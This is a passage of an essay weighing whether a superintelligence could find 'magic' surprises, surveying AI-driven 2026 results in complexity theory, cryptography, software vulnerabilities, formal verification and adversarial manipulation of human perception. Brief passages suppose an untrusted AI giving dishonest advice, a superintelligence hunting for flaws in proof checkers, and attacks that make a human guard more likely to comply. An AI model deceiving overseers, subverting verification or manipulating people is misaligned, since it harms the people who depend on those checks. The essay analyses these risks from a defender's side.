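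| Problem | Gain | Speed-up at *n* = 1 million | *n* needed for a twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | *n*^0.0008 | 1.1% | about 10^376 |
| Shortest paths | *n*^0.0005 | 0.7% | about 10^602 |
| 3SUM, if the exponent fell to 1.5 | *n*^0.5 | 1,000-fold | 4 |

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever have a list of 10^376 numbers. The table also ignores constant factors, which could easily make the new algorithms slower than the old ones at any practical size.

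People already knew a 3SUM algorithm that beats *n*^2 by a little less than a factor of log *n*. On paper, that is a bigger saving than *n*^0.0008 for any list that could exist. It did not refute the hypothesis, because log *n* eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. The hypothesis therefore depends on a distinction that matters a great deal to theorists but hardly at all in practice.

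The bottom row of the table is a reason not to be too reassured. Before the refutation, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams told Ryan Peterman in an interview that 3SUM already had a solution with exponent 1.5 in a restricted model of computation. This does not give an ordinary computer an algorithm that fast, but it was a hint that *n*^2 might not be optimal. Gasarch now suggests conjecturing that no algorithm has an exponent below 1.5, at least until an AI finds one that is slightly faster.

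The refutation of ETH was a much bigger event in theory. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(*Cn* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, which ETH ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation and reports that an internal Claude model discovered it. Both results have computer-checked proofs, and other researchers posted simpler versions within days.

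With logarithms to base 2 and *C* set to 1, the formula's exponent for a million variables is 0.97*n*, barely better than the *n* for trying every setting. It falls to half of *n* only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. The actual algorithm is worse. Szeider worked through its parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it tries every setting for any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, so the new idea could only help with puzzles too large for any computer to store.

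Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists results that researchers had proved by assuming ETH or its strong version, such as limits on how fast anyone can find a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Those limits may still be correct, but these proofs no longer support them. Gasarch had recently published a book on results of this kind, which Fortnow calls "badly timed". The new algorithm gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

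### The beliefs that held

By his own count, Gasarch was right about one of four beliefs. That one was the Unique Games conjecture, which implies that for many problems even finding a good approximate answer is hard. OpenAI's October release included a proof of it. A fair count also has to include beliefs outside Gasarch's list.

| Claim | What most experts expected | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
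| 3-SAT needs exponential time (ETH) | True | False |
| 3SUM needs about *n*^2 steps | True | False |
| All-pairs shortest paths needs about *n*^3 steps | True | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | True |
| Randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory | True | True |
| Unique Games conjecture | Opinions varied | True |
| Jacobian conjecture | Opinions varied | False |
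| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Opinions varied | False |
| P ≠ NP | True | Still open |

Mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November. The hypothesis is a claim about the zeros of a certain function, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. In December, Quanta Magazine reported two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials.

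The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials passes a particular test for being reversible near every point, then another polynomial map undoes it completely. The smooth Poincaré conjecture says that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar reported that an OpenAI model disproved it in six papers dated 4 December, by constructing "exotic" spheres that match only continuously. Both achievements were remarkable, but neither overturned a firm consensus. Many topologists already suspected that exotic spheres existed and had looked for them.

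Of the firm beliefs in the table, three failed and three held. That ratio means little by itself, because these are famous examples and not a random sample of the 372 problems. The kind of belief that failed is more informative, since all three were precise limits on the speed of an algorithm. VP ≠ VNP and P ≠ NP are much looser limits, and nobody has disproved either.

Expert opinion on P versus NP was unusually public, with Gasarch polling researchers and Ryan Williams publishing his estimated likelihoods for open problems in complexity theory. Williams gave P = NP a 20% chance, which Fortnow considered "nearly 20% too high" (Computational Complexity, 2018). Barak, in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012), tended to agree with Scott Aaronson's remark that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now count as a law of nature. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. Still, what happened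 to the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) makes Williams's caution look more reasonable than it did in 2018, since a surprising algorithm was found for the problem on which much of the theory rests.

In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson said he could not tell whether a proof would take decades, centuries or millennia, because it would depend almost entirely on new knowledge. Experts who forecast when results would come, or who would find them, seem to have done worse than those who forecast what was true. Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his proofs, and that he "failed to imagine" AI would find the proofs itself in less than five years.

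### What a long record of failure is worth

Three widely believed hypotheses were disproved in one month of 2026. Until then, Fortnow's field had seemed to offer excellent evidence for diminishing returns to astonishment. In 2018 he had also remarked that it had seen no surprise on the scale of P = NP since the early 1990s. Researchers had found unexpected proofs, but "the theorems themselves surprised no one".

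I think the quiet period is best explained by the limits of the people searching as well as the difficulty of the problems. Hundreds of capable people failing for decades is good evidence that no easy improvement exists, but much weaker evidence against improvements that only a different kind of searcher would find. The magic argument is about the situation we had reached by October 2026, when a new kind of searcher had arrived and understanding had not declined.

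The results also probably overstate how often experts are wrong about hardness. As Fortnow pointed out in 2018, showing that a problem is easier than people thought takes only one algorithm, while showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. A false belief about hardness is therefore likely to be disproved sooner than a true one is proved. OpenAI's AI solved 372 problems, under 10% of those it tried, and many of the beliefs about the more than 3,300 it left unsolved may be correct.

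A defender faces the same asymmetry, because the attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender would like a proof that none exists. The surprises in mathematics had very little practical effect, which supports the diminishing-returns thesis's claim that surprises become smaller. Its other claim, that they become rarer, held only while the searchers stayed the same.

### Cryptography

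Cryptography also relies on beliefs about which problems are hard, and unlike most of the failed hypotheses, these beliefs protect people's money and secrets. The widely used system RSA, for example, is safe only if factoring very large numbers is hard. In the 2022 article he now looks back on, Fortnow argued that AI was bringing most of the benefits of P = NP "without losing cryptography".

The first challenge concerned "post-quantum" systems, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. Some standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, with extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient. In November Anthropic shared an attack on structured lattices with outside cryptographers. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), describes a result similar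 to the one for ETH. As the systems get larger, the difficulty of breaking them with a quantum computer grows much more slowly than experts had believed. But at the sizes people use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already far from feasible.

Anthropic's models found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of their results strengthened the theory behind them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) considers this meaningful evidence that systems based on these lattices are secure. It should count for more than another year of failed human attempts, because the same research did find something new about structured lattices.

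Two days after that assessment, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced a separate problem. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A cryptography researcher called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

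On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. Even so, they brought forward their own move to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

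Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not say whether it involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected any use of it to remain "the domain of national security" and beyond the reach of criminals. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems.

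### What can be concluded without the details

At least one belief about widely used cryptography was wrong, but only a small group knows how wrong. Cryptographers may call something a weakness because it lets an attack take less computation than the designers intended, even if the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe. The official reassurances are consistent with such a weakness. The companies' haste suggests something worse, or a fear that AI will soon turn a small weakness into a large one. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. The NSA's guidance also allows larger RSA keys as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if RSA were completely broken.

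Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too. Anyone who did so in secret would have had a power close to magic, because they could have read messages that the senders had good reason to think were safe, and the senders might never have found out. Moving to new systems would not fully undo the damage, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, according to the NSA.

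CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations and building systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken scheme. An attacker would then have to break both schemes in a combination, so one unexpected theorem would be less likely to expose everything. This defence is useful because nobody has to guess which belief will fail next.

### The argument from AES-128

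An earlier argument against expecting magic uses AES-128, a standard cipher that scrambles data with a secret 128-bit key. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible keys. The best published attacks on the full cipher are only slightly faster. The argument is that even a vast intelligence might barely improve on these attacks, because there may be nothing much better to find.

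The December announcement probably does not refute this. The companies recommend post-quantum standards, which replace the methods used to agree on keys and sign documents. These standards do not replace AES, so adopting them would not fix a weakness in it. This is only an inference from the advice, and the secret findings could include more than the advice covers.

The sizes of the October surprises also support the argument. If the exponent of an attack on AES-128 fell by the same proportion as the exponent for 3SUM, the work would drop from 2^128 steps to about 2^127.95, a saving of 3.5%. A practical attack would need to take something like 2^80 steps, about 280 trillion times fewer than 2^128.

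However, nobody has proved that such an attack is impossible. Confidence in AES-128 rests largely on many years of failed attacks, the same sort of evidence that people had for ETH. AES needs less of the algebraic structure that attackers can exploit than RSA and structured lattices do. I still expect it to survive, though I am somewhat less confident than I was before October. But an attacker who cannot break the cipher may be able to steal the key through a flaw in the software that uses it.

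## Computer security: whether unknown flaws run out

An attacker can sometimes get a secret key without breaking the cipher or finding a mistake in the program. In *Announce*, Kocher (1995) told a cryptography mailing list that someone could find secret keys by measuring how long a system takes to process messages, and that quite a few existing products might be at risk. The designers of those products had thought of encryption as a function that takes a message and a key and returns a result. But a real computer takes time to calculate that result, and the time often depended slightly on the key. Kocher's follow-up paper in 1996, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, describes the attack as needing little computation.

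### Attacks through a layer the defenders had not modelled

Computer security is less like chess than it first appears. People designed the machines and wrote the programs, so they should not be missing a law of nature the way the 10th-century householder was, but nobody designs a whole computer at once. Programmers rely on a simplified description of the processor, processor designers rely on a simplified description of the circuits, and the circuits obey physics that neither description fully covers. An attack can exploit whatever the descriptions leave out.

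Programmers assume, for example, that reading one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that this was false for most of the memory they tested. The memory cells were so small and close together that reading one row many times could change data in neighboring rows. A later summary, *RowHammer* (2016), reports that 110 of 129 memory modules had the fault, including every one from 2012 and 2013. In 2015, researchers at Google exploited the fault from an ordinary program to take control of a computer. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, consider it perhaps the first circuit-level failure to become a practical and widespread security problem.

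The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, disclosed in January 2018, came from a technique that makes processors fast. A modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work still changes which data are in the processor's fast temporary memory, and a program can detect the change by timing, then use it to infer data it has no permission to read. Mainstream processors had worked this way since the mid-1990s. Nobody reported the problem for two decades, and then several groups, including one that Kocher belonged to, found it independently at about the same time.

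These attacks fit the definition of strong uncontainability well. A careful programmer in 2005, shown a program that repeatedly reads the same few memory addresses, would probably have called it pointless. They would have needed to learn how memory circuits work before they saw the danger.

But somebody already knew each of the missing facts. Chip engineers had known for decades that memory cells can disturb their neighbours, and processor designers knew that discarded instructions left traces. The attackers' contribution was to combine one profession's knowledge with another's. This weakens the earlier objection that a superintelligence would learn only facts somebody already knows by reading everything people have written. Such facts can be enough to break into a system if its defenders don't know them.

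Critics can fairly reply that discoveries like these are rare. These are three of the most important in more than twenty years, and criminals seem to have made little use of the two hardware attacks, presumably because ordinary programming mistakes are easier to exploit. But each discovery led to a long series of others. For years, researchers kept finding new variants of Spectre and new ways around manufacturers' protections against Rowhammer.

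### Thompson's circuit

An attacker can use a layer without knowing about it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip with connections that software can rearrange. The chip had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using a patch of 100 cells and no clock. After thousands of generations, the algorithm produced a circuit that worked.

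Some of the cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. They apparently influenced their neighbours through some physical effect that designers of digital circuits deliberately ignore.

The algorithm could find this because it tested its candidates on a physical chip. A simulation would have contained only the effects that somebody had thought to include. So the circuit is good evidence that searching finds mechanisms nobody had in mind, but it also suggests that an AI could not discover all of them by thought alone. The circuit also worked less well on another part of the same chip, and it worked only within a limited range of temperatures. An attacker who finds tricks this way needs to practise on the target or something very like it.

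### Sparse or dense

Most break-ins depend on mistakes in programs rather than on physics. If these mistakes run out as people fix them, that supports the thesis of diminishing returns to astonishment.

In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. The answer affects how much defenders gain by fixing them. Suppose an attacker secretly knows of one flaw in a program, and the defenders find and fix 100 flaws at random. If the program has 200 flaws, they have a 50% chance of fixing the attacker's. If it has 20,000, the chance is 0.5%.

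In a speech the same year, Dan Geer, another security expert, proposed that the US government buy flaws by offering ten times what anyone else would pay, and then publish them so that vendors could fix them. He accepted that this would work only if flaws are sparse. Ten years earlier, Eric Rescorla had looked through records of published flaws for evidence that flaws were running out, and found little. He doubted that hunting for flaws was worth the trouble, because publishing one also helps attackers against anyone who is slow to install the fix.

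Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found better evidence for depletion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years. About 62% of the reported flaws had been in the code since the beginning of the study, and reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time. But the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years before anyone reported them.

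This seemed to give modest support to the view that flaws run out, but only the flaws that searchers of the time could find were running out. In 2026, AI models found more in the same operating system. *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* (eWeek) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview discovered a 27-year-old bug in it, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in its kernel, the core of the system. Both mistakes date from the years that Ozment and Schechter studied.

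### Estimating what is left

There is a standard way to estimate how much a search has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and software testers now use it too. If a search has produced *N* finds, and *f*₁ kinds of thing have turned up exactly once, then:

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

So if 1,000 finds include 20 kinds seen only once, the next find has about a 2% chance of being something new.

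If one of the 1,000 finds is picked at random, there is a 2% chance that its kind is missing from the other 999, because 20 of the finds are of kinds that appear only once. The next find from the same search is in nearly the same position, so it has about a 2% chance of being a new kind.

The estimate is about the next find, so it doesn't measure how many kinds of flaw remain or how much damage they could do. The missing 2% could be one fairly common flaw or ten thousand very rare ones.

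A more serious problem for a defender is that the formula assumes the next searcher will look in the same way as the previous ones. Suppose a new attacker makes half of its finds in parts of the program that the old search never reached, and the other half in the old places. All of the first half and 2% of the second half are new, so 51% of the attacker's finds are new. The defender would still estimate 2% from the old records. Refining the statistics cannot fix this, because the old finds contain no information about places where nobody looked.

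In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied how quickly returns diminish for a single method of finding bugs. Fuzzing means feeding a program enormous numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within the same time requires exponentially more machines, so a tester might have to double the number of machines for every new bug.

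A program might have one flaw that a random input triggers one time in a million, another triggered one time in two million, another one time in four million, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs tried would then reveal about one more flaw. Finding ten more in the same time would take 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many machines.

These diminishing returns limit attackers as well as defenders. An attacker with 1,000 times the defender's machines and the same fuzzer would find only about ten extra flaws, though one may be enough. Finding the last few flaws by fuzzing alone is also very expensive for a defender. The result applies only to the same fuzzer, so someone with a different method starts on a new curve of diminishing returns.

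### What AI found in Firefox

The web browser Firefox is the best-documented case of a new method being used to look for flaws in software that experts had already examined closely. Its maker, Mozilla, has spent years fuzzing it and pays outsiders who report flaws. In early 2026, Mozilla also began using AI models to find them.

| Model | Flaws found in Firefox | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, in two weeks | 22 | 14 |
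| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in April | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November | 81 | 81 |

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the source for the first row, points out that 14 was almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. So Mythos Preview's 180 was more than twice that year's total. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 "an extraordinary number". The last row is from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026).

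Several of the flaws were old. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. It also lists a mistake in handling very long tables, which fuzzers had missed for years although a tiny test was enough to show it. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla's conclusions nevertheless favor critics of the magic argument. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws. It rejects the prediction that future models will uncover new forms of vulnerability that "defy our current comprehension", because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. Mozilla believes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

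The observation about human researchers is valuable because Mozilla's engineers had to understand each flaw well enough to fix it. In this debate's terms, the finds were unpredicted moves whose danger became clear once they were explained. But there are reasons not to extend the conclusion to a superintelligence.

Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be roughly as good as the best humans at finding flaws, so it would be expected to find flaws that the best humans could have found. Later models are stronger but still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real systems with no planted flaws, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the "elite" ones. Firefox has not yet been searched by anything far better than people at finding flaws.

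Mozilla's method also favoured familiar kinds of flaw. The model had to produce a test demonstrating each flaw, and Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when standard tools report particular memory errors. Such a search is very good at removing false alarms, but it could easily miss a flaw that produces none of the usual symptoms. It would have missed Rowhammer, which is not in the browser's code.

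The number of defects is finite only for a fixed program, and developers keep changing Firefox. Mozilla itself warns in a footnote that code written with AI might outgrow human understanding, so that bugs become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

### Whether the supply is shrinking

*AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that by November, Mozilla was devoting 27% of its Firefox engineering effort to security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Google's Chrome browser had a record 429 fixes in June. These figures show that unknown flaws had not run out, but they are a poor guide to whether the supply is shrinking. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warns that published counts are not a reliable measure of security, and Mozilla has changed how it counts. The fall from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 in the table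 is an equally poor guide, because two models with different methods and budgets searched different versions of the program.

How often separate searchers find the same flaw is a better guide to how many remain. If a second team rediscovers most of what the first team found, there are probably few flaws left that either could find. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's coding agent flagged patterns matching four of six flaws that later received official numbers. The flaws were in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. If other people found those six independently, the agent was catching roughly two thirds of what they could find. But six is a very small sample, and the estimate is too high if everyone finds the same easy flaws first.

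Two days before the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May, Mozilla fixed a single Firefox flaw that OpenAI's researchers had found with AI. Five of the six entries against Firefox had withdrawn by the time the contest began or withdrew soon after. The contestants may have had other reasons, but if most of them had been relying on that flaw, then some of the best human hackers could find few exploitable flaws in Firefox. GPT-6 Cyber could evidently find more. A program can therefore have almost no flaws left that one kind of searcher can find, but still have many that another can.

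The strongest sign that unknown flaws can run out comes from curl, a data-transfer program that people have examined unusually thoroughly. Several AI tools had already scanned it when Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The diminishing-returns thesis predicts this result, since it holds that a better model will find little more in a well-understood domain. Curl is much smaller than a browser, so examining Firefox as thoroughly would take far more work.

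Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence in June, distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at building attacks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. Serious flaws reported across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had also begun spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

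The difference between the two skills affects how safe a defender is. A flaw that nobody can use is harmless, and defenders often leave such flaws alone. If attackers become much better at using flaws, known ones become dangerous even if nobody discovers anything new in the code. Epoch AI notes that two security companies saw Mythos Preview combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

### The PHP flaws

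This happened on a large scale with PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but people thought nobody could exploit them and left them unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks from two flaws that had been in PHP for more than ten years. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the maintainers had known about the problem for two years.

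This is closer to magic than anything in Mozilla's list. The experts had seen the weak point and wrongly concluded it led nowhere, much as German scientists had concluded that centimetre radar would not work. The comparison is imperfect because the maintainers had not seen the finished attack. If someone had shown it to them in 2024, they could have run it and seen it work.

A defender can guard against this mistake without being able to imagine the attack. Mozilla generally assumes that a memory error might be exploitable with enough effort, and fixes it without trying to find out whether it is. This means a lot of work on bugs that would never have hurt anyone, but it protects against an attacker who is cleverer than the people who would have judged the bugs.

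The discoverers told the PHP Foundation months in advance, and the largest web hosts got fixes before the public release on 21 October. The wave of break-ins that many people feared did not follow. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. That is hard to judge, since the reaction may be why so little happened.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several companies saw attempts to exploit them before the fixes came out. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Independent discovery would resemble the history of Spectre, a flaw that nobody reported for many years before several groups found it at nearly the same time. If AI tools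 make independent discovery common, flaws will stay secret for less time, which helps defenders who have similar tools.

### Proof as a way to narrow the domain

Searching for flaws can never show that none remain. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, can do so within limits. The proof covers every possible input, so it can rule out strategies that the defender could never have imagined. Confidence in a verified program is like confidence that chemistry cannot turn lead into gold, because it comes from a general argument rather than a long record of failed attempts.

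The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls what every other program on a machine may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code behave as specified. They later proved that a correctly configured kernel prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data except where the configuration allows it.

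A small verified kernel can protect a much larger system by confining the unverified parts. In a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird. A team of professional hackers, given access to one part of the helicopter's computer, could not break into the rest in six weeks. Their failure would be weak evidence by itself, for the reasons given above, but it is consistent with the proof.

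Tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions, offer a more systematic comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random programs and checked whether different compilers translated them correctly. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in every compiler they tested, even widely used ones that had been tested for years.

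One of the compilers was CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The group tested it for about six years of processor time and found no case in which the verified core produced wrong code. The mistakes they found were in parts that the proof did not cover. As far as anyone could tell, verification had removed the usual kinds of error from the core, not just made them rarer.

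### Failures at the edge of a proof

Errors in verified systems tend to turn up in whatever the proof leaves out. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens discovered a flaw in WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. Years earlier, other researchers had proved that the messages exchanged at the start of a connection keep the encryption key secret and confirm who is at the other end. Those theorems are still correct, but the mathematical model did not include the moment when a device starts using the key. An attacker could interfere at that moment and weaken the encryption.

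Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for similar failures in three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they report 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers. None was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Most were where the verified code met ordinary software, for example where it relied on the operating system to handle files or messages in a certain way. A few were in the specifications and in the tools that checked the proofs.

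This partly helps defenders, because the boundary is much smaller than the whole program and people know where to look for it. Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs by reviewing and testing a fairly small amount of code. But attackers can read the same assumptions, and some of them are hard to check.

Assumptions about hardware are the most difficult. The seL4 proof assumes that memory keeps what the kernel puts there, but Rowhammer makes this false on many machines. The proof also doesn't cover timing leaks such as Spectre. More careful mathematics in 2009 would not have prevented these gaps, because preventing them required knowing that these effects mattered. Formal verification therefore handles unknown consequences of known rules very well, but it can still fail when a rule is missing.

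### AI and the cost of proof

Developers verify very little software, mainly because it takes so much work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. If effort grew only in proportion to size, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years.

AI is reducing the work needed to prove software correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. The tasks were short programs, far simpler than an operating system kernel. But the results predate AI's computer-checked proofs of October 2026, so they very likely understate what current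 models can do.

Verification also lets defenders use help from an AI they do not trust. An earlier objection was that a second AI might give dishonest advice about how to resist the first. Dishonesty matters much less when the advice comes with a proof, because a small program can check each step however the AI arrived at it. People still have to trust the checker. Developers have found errors in proof checkers before, and a superintelligence would have a strong motive to look for another. But examining a few thousand lines of checking code is far easier than examining everything an AI might write.

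People also have to make sure that the specification describes what they want, which no checker can do alone. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into general use, and he expects writing specifications to become the main difficulty once it does. A specification might correctly require that only an administrator can grant a program full access to a machine. An attacker who persuades the administrator to grant it will gain that access even though the kernel behaves exactly as its designers proved it would.

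## The human mind: how far persuasion and perception can be exploited

Nobody can write a specification for the human administrator, because the brain evolved rather than being designed, and psychologists know only some of the rules it follows. Supporters of the magic argument therefore see the human mind, with its history of surprising weaknesses, as the most likely place for magic. The mind is also hard to put out of an AI's reach, because an AI that nobody listens to is of little use.

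In this domain, magic would be a picture, sound or sentence that a psychologist would not expect to work even after seeing it. The online essay *The Power of Intelligence* argues that there is a limit to how well the human brain can be predicted. But an attacker only needs to make one response from a guard more likely, which doesn't require predicting everything the guard will think.

### Errors of perception

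When two lines are the same length but one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has the arrowheads reversed, most people see the second line as longer, even after measuring both. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that researchers use such illusions to work out what assumptions perception relies on. Nobody designed human vision to make these mistakes. Explaining an illusion doesn't remove it, but it does help people recognize when they should measure instead of trusting their eyes.

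People make illusions by hand, but a computer can search automatically for inputs that cause errors. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model go wrong, such as a photo of a school bus changed slightly so that a neural network labels it an ostrich. Researchers long assumed that these changes had no effect on people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether photos altered to fool ten neural networks at once would also fool people. They showed 38 people photos for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked whether each was, for example, a cat or a dog. People made more mistakes on the altered photos than on the originals or on photos with the same alteration turned upside down, so lower image quality alone doesn't explain the errors. In another test, where neither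 answer was right, people shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog" chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance. This bias was significant only when they answered quickly, and people with unlimited time generally saw what was there.

The effects were small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, in which errors increased by between 4 and 9 percentage points. The researchers then removed the time limit and asked people which of two nearly identical versions of a photo looked more like a cat, even if the photo showed an omelette. With the smallest alteration, which changed each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had played no part in making the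 images agreed on 85.3%.

One person would have to make about 2,500 such choices before anyone could reliably distinguish a 52% rate from guessing. Among a million people who were otherwise evenly split, the same effect would add 20,000 choices for the favoured option. An effect that is useless against a particular guard could matter in a close election, if it worked on judgements of trustworthiness as well as judgements about cats. Veerabadran and colleagues leave that question open. An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks fell almost to chance under careful controls.

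*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found a much larger effect with a better search. The researchers designed the alterations using networks trained to resist small changes to pictures, which makes the networks' remaining errors more like human ones. Viewers saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer named the original animal. In a second experiment, 60% named the animal the researchers had picked in advance, compared with 11% for guessing. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had very little effect.

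This is the strongest support for the magic argument in the research on perception. Scientists had thought that human vision was stable against changes this small, partly because they had been searching with the wrong kind of network. As with software flaws, finding few weaknesses may only mean that the search method was limited. However, the altered pictures contain recognisable features of the new animal, so a viewer who reports a bird may have been shown a minimal drawing of one. That would be skilled retouching, which is much less alarming than mind control.

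Other searches have also produced unsurprising images. *NeuroVolve* (2025) describes a program that evolved images to raise or lower activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and reports a test of them on six people in a scanner. The images meant to raise activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, and those meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles. Researchers are now tailoring images to individual viewers, as in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), and optimising them to influence people's choices. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) reports that people were substantially more likely to pick AI-optimised images than the originals.

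### How far a conversation moves opinions

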